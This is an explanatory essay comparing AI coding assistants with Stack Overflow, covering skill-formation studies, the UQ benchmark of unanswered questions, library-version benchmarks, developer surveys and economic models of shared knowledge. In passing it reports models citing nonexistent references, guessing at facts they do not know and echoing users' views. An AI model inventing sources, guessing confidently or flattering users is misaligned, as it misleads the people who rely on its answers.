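In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what people remember after getting help. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half used documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*.

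Shen and Tamkin's study reasonably compares an assistant with the help programmers used before ChatGPT, but it doesn't test Stack Overflow itself, because participants had no time to post a question and wait for an answer. Trio was also relatively little known, as Shen and Tamkin judged from the small number of Stack Overflow questions about it, so web searches would have found fewer useful pages than usual.

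Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored about 50%, and the other group about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but the difference they report, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors. They suggest that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

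The assistant group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 people with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Since nobody could work past 35 minutes, the averages probably understate how much time the assistant saved.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

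| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for finished code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
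| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows, who left most of the work to the AI, averaged 33% on the quiz. The other 12 averaged 69%, slightly better than the group without AI, so the overall gap came from the first 12. These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

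In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial doesn't show that AI made participants slower. It also tested them immediately after about half an hour with one library, which is little evidence of what they would know after months of using the library at work.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording. Other trials without such checks may underestimate the effects of AI, whether good or bad, because some of the comparison group could be using it too.

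Two other studies support the idea that learning depends on how much work people do themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more. How often they asked for help made no clear difference to their improvement once the researchers allowed for effort and initial ability.

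*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing their own work improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had qualified for major international contests. It is observational, so the link may exist because programmers who were already struggling relied more on AI.

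## Tests on unanswered and new questions

Nearly all the questions in those tests already had answers, so a model could often do well by recombining what it had read. Question-and-answer sites also produce new answers, and an assistant that only repeated old ones could not replace them. Some economists predict that such an assistant's answers would become outdated once people stopped posting on the forums it learned from. Hard questions also make up a growing share of what people still post. Two kinds of question test whether AI can produce new answers: old ones that no volunteer managed to answer, and ones about software that changed after the model's training ended.

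### Stack Exchange questions that nobody had answered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and reduced them to 500.

| Stage | What a question needed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No answers after at least two years, despite plenty of views and upvotes | 33,916 |
| Screening by language models | A clear, objective question, solvable in principle but probably too hard for GPT-4o | 7,685 |
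| Human review | A reviewer's judgement that it was worth including | 500 |

The minimum number of views ranged from 200 to 2,000, depending on how busy the site was. Requiring this many views makes it more likely that capable people had seen the question and failed to answer it, though some questions may not have reached anyone who could. In the second stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, estimated the chance that GPT-4o had succeeded. Questions stayed in only if that estimate was 40% or lower.

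Of the final 500 questions, 395 are about science (including mathematics) and only 52 are about technology. The second stage also removed questions without an objective answer, so the set contains no requests for advice.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, so they used OpenAI's o3 model to screen the candidate answers. The model inferred the question each answer seemed to address, looked for factual and logical errors, and then judged whether the answer was correct. It ran each check three times, and a single failure was enough to reject the answer.

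In a test on very hard exam questions with known answers, this screen passed only 34% of the correct answers, and only 31% of the answers it passed were correct. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply asked whether each answer was right, it accepted 91% of the correct answers, but only 13% of the answers it accepted were correct.

People then checked some of the answers that had passed. These were the results by 22 September 2025:

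| Model | Answers that passed the screen | Checked by people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 (15.0%) | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 (8.8%) | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 (5.0%) | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 (5.0%) | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 (2.2%) | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 (1.4%) | 3 | 0 |

Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed the screen. Experts, including some of the original askers, checked answers to 91 of these questions and confirmed solutions to ten. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and only one came from Stack Overflow. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the screen had not caught.

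The often-quoted 15% is therefore the share of o3-pro's answers that passed another model's screening, and most of those that people checked were wrong. But the ten confirmed solutions, 2% of the set, probably undercount the correct answers. Nobody had checked the other 53 questions, and the screening had probably discarded some correct answers. Nie and colleagues also note that it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the answers that people finished checking were more likely to be wrong.

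In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions and nine models, none of them released in 2026. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 17.6%, but no one had confirmed any of its 88 passing answers. According to another page, UQ's *DeepSeek R1*, no one had yet checked an answer from August 2025 to a question about the physics of a gas. No later results appear to be public. The total of ten therefore mainly reflects how much checking people have done, and it is a poor guide to what AI can solve in late 2026.

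### New answers in mathematics

Mathematics gives a much better idea of what newer models can do. *OEIS Open* (2026) lists several open problems that AI solved in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. That conjecture gives a condition under which another polynomial transformation should reverse a given one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also lists an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years.

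These results show that a language model can do more than rearrange answers people have already written. They do not show that every unanswered question is now easy, or that every solved one was hard. *OEIS Open* draws its problems from an online encyclopaedia of number sequences and warns that most of these problems have probably had little attention. The same may be true of some questions in UQ. It makes little difference to the person who asked whether a question went unanswered because it was hard or because nobody had tried it.

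AI can also solve problems that interest mainly specialists. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which one set of AI agents writes proofs and another checks them. Mathematicians who assessed its solutions to open problems found them correct, original and nontrivial, and compared several to papers in established journals.

Finding mistakes in a new proof can still be slow. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a checking system called OSVerify, which found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify also found a major error in a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated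 the proof.

OSVerify gives the work of finding possible errors and the work of judging them to separate steps. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, also give a formula for how much reading such a screen leaves for experts. Let p be the share of candidate answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers the screen rejects, and k the share of correct answers it keeps. For each correct answer they find, experts must read on average

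1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (pk)

answers. If 2% of candidates are correct and there is no screen, that is 50 answers. In one test on research-level problems, OSVerify rejected 60% of wrong answers while losing at most 5% of correct ones. At those rates, the experts would read about 22. The screen saves more than half the work, but 21 of the 22 answers are still wrong.

Mathematicians can avoid much of this reading by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

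### A library function that changed

Programmers often need new answers because their software has changed, and models do worse on changes made after their training cutoffs. *RustEvo^2* (2025) tested models on changes to functions in the programming language Rust. Without documentation, the models completed 56% of tasks involving changes made before their cutoffs and about 30% of tasks involving later changes. The two groups contained different tasks, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap.

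An example from Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, shows what can go wrong. It uses Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A violin plot draws a smoothed outline of how data are spread, and programmers used to set the amount of smoothing with an argument called `bw`. Version 0.13.0 replaced it with `bw_method`, which sets the smoothing factor, and `bw_adjust`, which multiplies that factor. Suppose a user wants 1.5 times the usual smoothing. The first line below uses the old argument, which sets the smoothing factor itself to 1.5. The second uses the new multiplier and gives the user the right chart:

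```
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

Answering from memory, GPT-4o mini wrote the old line, even though the task named version 0.13.0.

The documentation for that version lists both new arguments, so a model can choose the right one if it finds the correct page and follows it.

A coding agent can run the old line, but the program doesn't crash. Seaborn 0.13.0 prints a warning, treats the number as `bw_method` and draws a chart. With 100 data points, the usual smoothing factor is about 0.4, and the user wanted 1.5 times that, or about 0.6. The old line sets the factor itself to 1.5, which is 2.5 times the intended value. An agent that reads the warning can correct this, but one that only checks whether a chart appeared will return a misleading chart.

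Other changes are easier to catch. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Le Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes code that passed a web address to a function as `base_url`, when the installed version expected `baseurl`. Python stopped with an error, so an agent would have noticed the problem the first time it ran the code.

### Memory, documentation and running the code

Misra and colleagues tested models on 328 such problems from 26 Python libraries. The table shows how often the models' code passed hidden tests.

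| Model | From memory | With documentation | After seeing an error and trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |

Documentation helped all four models, and trying again after seeing an error helped them more. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of documentation, because the search system found only about half of the relevant pages. It may also overstate the benefit of second attempts, because the researchers supplied the test that produced the error, and an agent working on a real project often has to write its own.

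The team also tried agents that could search the web. With one search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems when it could not run code and 55.3% when it could. All these models are now old. Their training data included most of the library versions, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can distinguish between versions of the same library.

In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on library changes the models could not have seen. They wrote 30 small programming tasks that needed functions that had changed in popular Rust libraries in the previous six months. Each model attempted every task twice, once from memory and once with error messages from the compiler, the program that checks Rust code and translates it into a form the computer can run. With the error messages, the model could revise its work up to 15 times.

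| Model | From memory | With compiler errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 78.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0% | 53.3% |

This is the best evidence that an assistant can answer questions about new software that no one has discussed on a forum. The models had no documentation in either condition, so the improvement came from the compiler's messages. Rust is a favourable case because its compiler is unusually strict and rejects many mistakes that in Python would cause an error only when the faulty line ran, if at all. Even so, about 8% of Opus 4.8's final programs compiled but failed their tests.

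AI models can make mistakes with recent library changes even when they have the documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* tested older models on 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023. When a model had only a short note describing the change, 43% of the programs in which it tried to apply the change ran successfully. Full documentation raised this to 66%. The models still invented arguments or misused real ones, though asking them to review their own code helped.

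Le-Anh and colleagues found that a library's source code was more useful than its documentation. In their tests on newer library versions, the model Kimi K2.5 solved 41.4% of tasks from the prompt alone, 40.4% with documentation and 46.3% with relevant parts of the installed source code. The source shows what a function does in the version the programmer has, including details the documentation may leave out. A coding agent can usually read the source of an open library and use it to answer some questions that once depended on a helpful maintainer.

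### Guessing

An agent will look something up only if it is uncertain of the answer. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on three scientific Python libraries. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0% on unchanged functions and 86.4% on changed ones. Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference, but describing what the function should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

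They also point out that when an agent's model lacks information about a change, it often uses an older, familiar function that still runs. Because nothing fails, nothing prompts the agent to check the documentation. The Seaborn example is close to this, since only a warning revealed the mistake.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess at facts they do not know. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline a question. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The company reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

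A rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model with this rate answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions. A model with a rate of 4% that answers only 40 correctly gives two or three wrong answers and declines the rest. (The numbers of correct answers are invented.) The first model helps more people but also misleads more. Which is better depends on how easily the person asking can spot a mistake and how much harm it would do.

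The large differences between models suggest that frequent guessing is avoidable in AI assistants. The test covers factual questions, though, so it does not measure how often a coding agent would guess when it could run the code or read the source.

No comparable rate exists for Stack Overflow's volunteers, because someone who doesn't know an answer can leave the question to somebody else. That can frustrate the asker, but the unanswered question is at least a public record that nobody has solved the problem. UQ's researchers could find three million such questions. When an assistant guesses, the question looks answered even though it is still open.

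### Problems that call for experience

An AI system can quickly test its work with a proof checker or a compiler and try again as often as its budget allows, but other technical questions have no such test. Suppose a network card drops its connection every few days, but only with one version of its firmware. The manual does not mention the fault, and a ten-minute test will not reproduce it. An assistant can suggest likely causes, but someone who changed the firmware on the same card and watched it for a month can report whether the connection still dropped.

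A coding agent could gather the same evidence if it had access to the machine and enough time. The obstacle is missing evidence, so a more intelligent model would not necessarily do better. The same is true of a cloud service with an unpublished limit. Customers cannot read the source code, so they have to experiment or learn from somebody who has already hit the limit. This may be one reason the number of questions about Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure fell relatively little in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

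A public forum is often no better than an AI assistant at solving problems specific to one organisation. A stranger on Stack Overflow cannot know why a company's payroll export has to run before midnight. A colleague may know, and an assistant with access to the company's records might find out. People also often cannot post enough detail for outsiders to help without revealing something confidential.

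Forums have a clearer advantage when many people each hold a small piece of the evidence. One report of a failing network card could be bad luck, but twenty reports that mention the same software version point to a cause. If those twenty people each ask an assistant in private, they may all get sensible suggestions, but the pattern may go unnoticed.

None of the benchmarks above tests this kind of problem. UQ's filters removed questions without an objective, verifiable answer, and the software benchmarks used only tasks that a computer could mark. A fair test would need faults that people had diagnosed but never written about publicly, along with access to the affected machines.

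## Surveys and interviews about why people still use human answers

In its annual Developer Survey, Stack Overflow asks programmers where they go for help and why, which benchmarks of AI assistants don't measure. The 2026 survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though many people skipped some questions (Stack Overflow, 2026).

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, of the 16,664 people who said where they look for answers, 83% search online and 70% ask AI. It also reports that 64% visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% visit it more to check the source of an AI answer.

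Some of the 83% who search online may stop at the search engine's AI summary and never read a human answer. People who want a human answer don't necessarily go to a forum either. For specific answers, respondents most often turned to the people they work with (72%), the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). Stack Overflow argues on a marketing page that developers still rely on communities, since 75% of them turn to other people when they don't trust an AI's output, but many of those people are probably colleagues.

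Stack Overflow (2025) asked respondents how often their visits to the site followed trouble with an AI tool. About 35% said this happened at least some of the time, 43% said rarely or almost never, and 22% did not use AI tools. Among AI users alone, about 45% said it happened at least some of the time, but just over half of that 45% said AI trouble caused fewer than half of their visits.

The company says the 16% in 2026 is lower than the year before. If it means lower than this 35%, the two figures aren't comparable, because someone who now visits only after a bad AI answer, and far less often than in 2021, would count towards the 35% but not the 16%.

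### Whether trust in AI rose from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow's 2026 results page announces that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the answers people could choose. In 2025, they rated their trust on a scale that ran from high trust to distrust. In 2026, they picked one of six statements, and 14,304 people replied:

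| Statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first four rows add up to the 87%. A programmer who checks every line because AI often makes mistakes could truthfully choose the first statement and could also have reported distrust in 2025.

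Grouping the responses differently leads to the opposite conclusion, that trust in AI has fallen. The company's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that only 23% of respondents trust AI for many tasks, compared with about 30% who trusted it in 2025. This comparison is no better, because the older scale did not mention particular tasks.

Stack Overflow also asked people about their general attitude to AI tools, and the answers barely changed. In 2025, 59.7% were positive and 20.4% negative, and in 2026, 62.0% were positive and 21.5% negative. This makes it hard to believe that trust nearly tripled over the same period.

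The earlier decline in trust is more credible. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share of programmers who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) cautions that the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which shifted some answers. A neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust, so it could explain part of the fall in trust but not the rise in distrust.

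In an independent survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 44.5% of respondents mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code, which falls between the two headline figures. Many more used AI anyway, 87% to generate code and 85% to debug, so people evidently rely on AI tools without fully trusting them.

### Who answers Stack Overflow's survey

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to see it. In 2025, 76% of respondents who said how long they had been members had used the site for at least six years, and only 2.6% for less than one. The survey therefore probably includes few programmers who learned to code with ChatGPT and never got into the habit of using forums.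 Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) also warns that the survey software blocks people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea, and that some people in China may have trouble reaching it.

These biases probably make the site look more useful to programmers in general than it is. People who have stopped visiting are unlikely to see the invitation, so the share who visit less for simple questions may be higher than 64%.

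The sample also changed between years. More than 49,000 people answered in 2025, over 50% more than in 2026. The share of respondents who work alone rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. The company suggests that AI agents are helping people set up on their own, but the increase could also come from a change in who answered the survey.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* draws less on Stack Overflow's audience. It surveyed 217 people recruited through Reddit, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, a survey-exchange website and flyers at the researchers' institution. It also interviewed 11 current forum users in August and November 2025, only six of whom named Stack Overflow among the sites they used most. The study is therefore better evidence of why people stay on forums in general than of why programmers left Stack Overflow.

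### Why people still value human answers

Several interviewees liked seeing other people respond to an answer. One, who writes on Stack Overflow and Quora, contrasted AI's confident replies with posts that come with "reputations, votes, and back-and-forth". Respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey ranked reading and voting on comments as the site activity that interested them most, ahead of asking or answering questions.

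A score alone can hide disagreement among voters. An answer with 40 up votes and 10 down votes has the same score, 30, as one with 30 up votes and no down votes. An assistant can list alternative solutions on request, but the reader sees only the ones the model selects.

Far more people want to read these disagreements than contribute to them. In 2025, 68% of respondents said they took part in questions and answers on the site less than once a year or never. Writing comments ranked seventh among the activities that interested them. In the survey of 217 forum users, people reported that commenting had dropped more than asking or answering since AI arrived.

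Dates help readers spot outdated answers. The same writer trusts posts with a "last updated" note and skips AI answers without one. Votes can mislead because old answers have had longer to collect them. For example, an answer from 2013 with 400 votes might recommend a function that the library has since removed, while a correct answer from last year has only 12. A reader who checks the dates may choose the newer answer rather than the one with more votes. An assistant that links to both posts can show the same dates, and a coding agent can also check which version of the library is installed on the programmer's machine.

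Readers also want to know who wrote an answer. One interviewee complained that with AI, "I can't verify who said it." Readers can examine a named author's history, although someone with a high reputation from answering Python questions may know little about graphics cards. In the year after ChatGPT's release, askers accepted a larger share of the answers from people who had mostly answered questions before the release, according to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*. That fits the idea that experience matters, but these people may have become choosier about which questions to answer.

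Seeing a person's name on an answer is less reassuring when that person may have pasted it from an AI. One interviewee could not always tell human posts from AI ones and vowed never to use AI. Two others concluded instead that if they could not tell the difference, they might as well ask an AI directly.

Personal experience is harder for an assistant to supply. A regular commenter on Reddit asks people whether something "actually works". For a rare fault, the most useful reply may be a comment that has no votes but was written by the only other person who has seen the fault. An assistant with web search can find and cite that comment only if someone has posted it.

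Such reports should help most with debugging. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a research review, describes a 44-person comparison in which ChatGPT gave better results on algorithms and library use, while Stack Overflow did better on debugging. The comparison predates today's coding agents.

Votes appear in most of these accounts as a sign of quality, but there is little evidence that they track correctness. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (Figl, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025), 91 people rated pieces of code on an imitation Stack Overflow page. They found code with comments more helpful than code without them, but an answer's score and position on the page made no significant difference to their ratings. However, the paper cites research in which developers often chose code by its score or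 accepted status without considering whether it was secure.

Both findings could be right if people use scores to decide what to read and then judge the answers for themselves. That is sensible as long as they can recognise a bad answer. The experiment measured perceived helpfulness, so it cannot show whether high-scoring answers are more often correct.

### Assistants that show their sources

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 93% of the 13,945 people who answered the question considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (Wang, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a chatbot that did so. The chatbot drew on posts from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and displayed previews of them with their authors, dates, votes and views.

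Twenty-eight people, nearly all of them graduate students, each completed four tasks with a different kind of help for each one. They then rated each kind of help from 1 to 7:

| Kind of help | Information is reliable | Easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot using Kaggle posts, with previews | 6.50 | 6.43 |
| Same chatbot, without previews | 5.21 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.64 | 5.43 |
| Browsing Kaggle | 5.07 | 2.86 |

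The same system generated the answers with and without previews, so better answers probably don't explain the 1.3-point gain in perceived reliability. Participants got their highest grades with the previews, but the difference from the version without them could have been due to chance. Showing sources can therefore make people trust an assistant much more even if it does little to help them find the right answer.

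Twenty-two of the 28 participants opened at least one original post, and 10 said they did so to check the chatbot's response. The version with previews also let people rank posts by votes or views, so the increase in trust could have come from the sources, the extra controls, or both. Sixteen participants switched the ranking to votes, which suggests that people use votes to choose what to read.

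In a follow-up with 12 of the participants, Wang and colleagues tried a display that grouped posts by the solution they recommended and showed how common each solution was. Participants said this kind of display made them more confident. An assistant could use one to show disagreement, but it would only show how popular each solution is, and several posts may repeat the same mistake.

An assistant can show readers most of what they value on a forum page, as long as the page exists and the assistant represents it accurately. But models can invent sources, as they did in many of the wrong answers to UQ's unanswered questions. A link is useful only if the page supports the answer and someone opens it.

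### Why people leave

Most of the 11 forum users went to AI first for quick or factual questions because a forum could take hours or days to reply. The writer who praised votes and discussion also admitted that they did not always care about accuracy, since a quick look was sometimes enough for an idle question.

People can also choose AI for its convenience even when they have serious doubts about it. The software engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) used to piece together help from Stack Overflow, documentation, YouTube tutorials and blogs, but now they mostly ask an AI. One engineer said jobs that once took a month or more now took a week. Engineers at all levels of experience worried about the security of AI-written code but still considered the tools indispensable.

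An assistant can also fit its answer to the programmer's own code. Someone reading an old forum page has to find the right question, replace the names in the example and work out whether the advice applies to their version of the software. The 2025 review reports that several developers moved from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT because its answers were faster and more tailored.

In the Kaggle experiment, 26 of the 28 participants found browsing the archive ineffective and slow, and four gave up partway through the task. On average, participants rated the human posts as slightly more reliable than GPT-4o alone, but their grades were lower when they browsed (3.32 out of 6, compared with 4.00). They had only 13 minutes for each task, so they could not post a question and wait for an answer.

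*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a survey of 410 developers in which the main reasons for not using AI assistants were code that failed to meet requirements (54%) and difficulty controlling the output (48%).

Patience matters most to people who are still learning, and an assistant will explain the same line as often as they ask. In the technical debt study, 15 of the 20 interviewees asked AI for explanations before giving it unfamiliar work. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) observed people programming with and without assistants, and those with AI expressed positive feelings more often, though this may be because the work was easier rather than because the help was kinder.

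AI assistants are sometimes too agreeable. The Reddit commenter who asks people what works complained that AI "only wants to echo and agree with me". A person who tells a programmer to abandon a bad design may be more useful than an assistant that helps build it.

Many people were also glad to escape Stack Overflow's moderators. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile treatment for the site's decline. People can ask an assistant a basic question without other users ridiculing it or a moderator closing it. This may appeal even to people who would have received a polite answer, because they cannot know that before they post. None of these surveys measures how many people left out of fear and how many wanted a faster reply.

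### Comparing what people say with what they do

Han and colleagues found a fall in basic questions, which fits the claim that people visit less for simple questions. The observed programming sessions are also consistent with this claim, since people with an assistant spent less time looking for information elsewhere.

People's accounts of how they check AI answers are harder to confirm. Several of the forum users described starting with AI and then verifying its answer in a community. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that a February 2026 survey, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, also found that developers use traditional online resources to validate AI. But most people evidently do not visit Stack Overflow more often to do this, since the figure for those who do is only 16%.

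Some of this checking may not involve another person. In the technical debt study, 19 of the 20 interviewees said they built their own understanding of unfamiliar work before delegating it to AI. Fifteen did this by asking the AI, while only six consulted documentation or other references. People may also overstate how careful they are, because few programmers want to admit to a researcher that they paste in code they have not read.

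Developers can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study in which most participants preferred Copilot even though it didn't improve their speed or success. In the 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Developers who say they left a forum because AI is quicker may therefore be sincere, even if AI isn't quicker for every task.

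The survey also relied on memory, which is a problem because few people can recall exactly how often they posted three years earlier. The 217 forum users rated how often they had asked questions before AI and how often they did now, and the average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.18, while new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99%. The survey covered many sites and reached people who still use them, which probably explains most of the difference, but inaccurate recall may also contribute.

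People may not mention everything that affects whether they use human answers. A programmer who used to reach Stack Overflow through a search engine may now read the AI summary above the results and stop there. They never decided to leave the site, so they might not mention the change in an interview. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* recommends combining what people report with records of their activity on the sites. These records could show how often people who say they verify AI answers actually open a human answer.

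## Economic models of AI assistants and forums

Programmers who leave forums for AI assistants mostly say they want quicker answers. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models to work out whether such choices, though sensible for each person, can leave programmers as a group worse off. The models cannot measure any such loss, but they show what conditions it would require, and some of those conditions have been tested since 2022.

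### Why private answers can leave everyone worse off

Public goods, such as solved questions on an open website, tend to suffer from free riding, where people benefit from something without helping to provide it. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) describes experiments in which people contributed something, but less than would have been best for the group. Stack Overflow had free riders long before ChatGPT. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* cites earlier research in which active users who asked more tended to contribute less.

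Question-and-answer sites benefited even from people who had no wish to contribute. Someone who only wanted to fix their own program had to ask in public, so later readers could use the answer too. An AI assistant can help the same person without leaving a public answer for others.

Suppose an AI answer is worth 10 to the asker and a forum answer is worth 8, because it takes longer to arrive. The forum answer is also worth 5 in total to other programmers who find it later. Each asker gains 2 by choosing the assistant. But if everyone does so, each programmer loses the 5 they used to get, on average, from answers to other people's questions, and ends up with 10 instead of 13.

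These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the 5, which would be close to zero for a question the archive already answers and far higher for the first report of a new fault.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the argument to a whole community. In its model, people who work something out learn about their own situation and also unintentionally add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Accurate AI advice about their situation gives them less reason to make the effort. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so once it starts to shrink, people try even less. If people cut their effort sharply when advice improves, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good personal advice.

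The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, concludes from it that there should be a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. The model is weak support for such drastic measures because nobody has measured its tipping point. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that some general knowledge survives if AI can produce part of it without people. This exception matters more now that AI systems prove new theorems and test their own code. The model also supports a less drastic remedy, since better ways of pooling what people learn always make the community in the model better off.

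### An assistant that goes out of date

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, modelled competition between an assistant such as ChatGPT and a forum such as Stack Overflow. In each round of the model, every user takes their questions to one or the other. The assistant becomes less valuable with each round since its last training, because its knowledge becomes outdated as software changes. The forum has a network effect, so it is more valuable to each user when more people use it.

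Users choose by comparing what the two were worth in the previous round. If the assistant was worth A and the forum F, the share of users who choose the assistant next is

p = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βF))

The number β is the users' sensitivity. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values nearly all of them pick whichever was better last time. Welfare is the average value that users get in a round:

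welfare = p × (value of the assistant) + (1 − p) × (value of the forum)

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's example, the assistant is worth 3 × 0.5^t when t rounds have passed since its training, the forum is worth 1 − p, and β is 1. Everyone starts with the assistant, and the company never retrains it. In the first round the assistant is worth 3 and the empty forum is worth 0, so the share choosing the assistant in the second round is e^3 / (e^3 + e^0), or about 95%. By then the assistant is worth 1.5 and the forum 0.05, which makes welfare about 1.43. The same steps give the later rounds:

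| Round | Share using the assistant | Assistant's value | Forum's value | Welfare | Total so far | Total with the forum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
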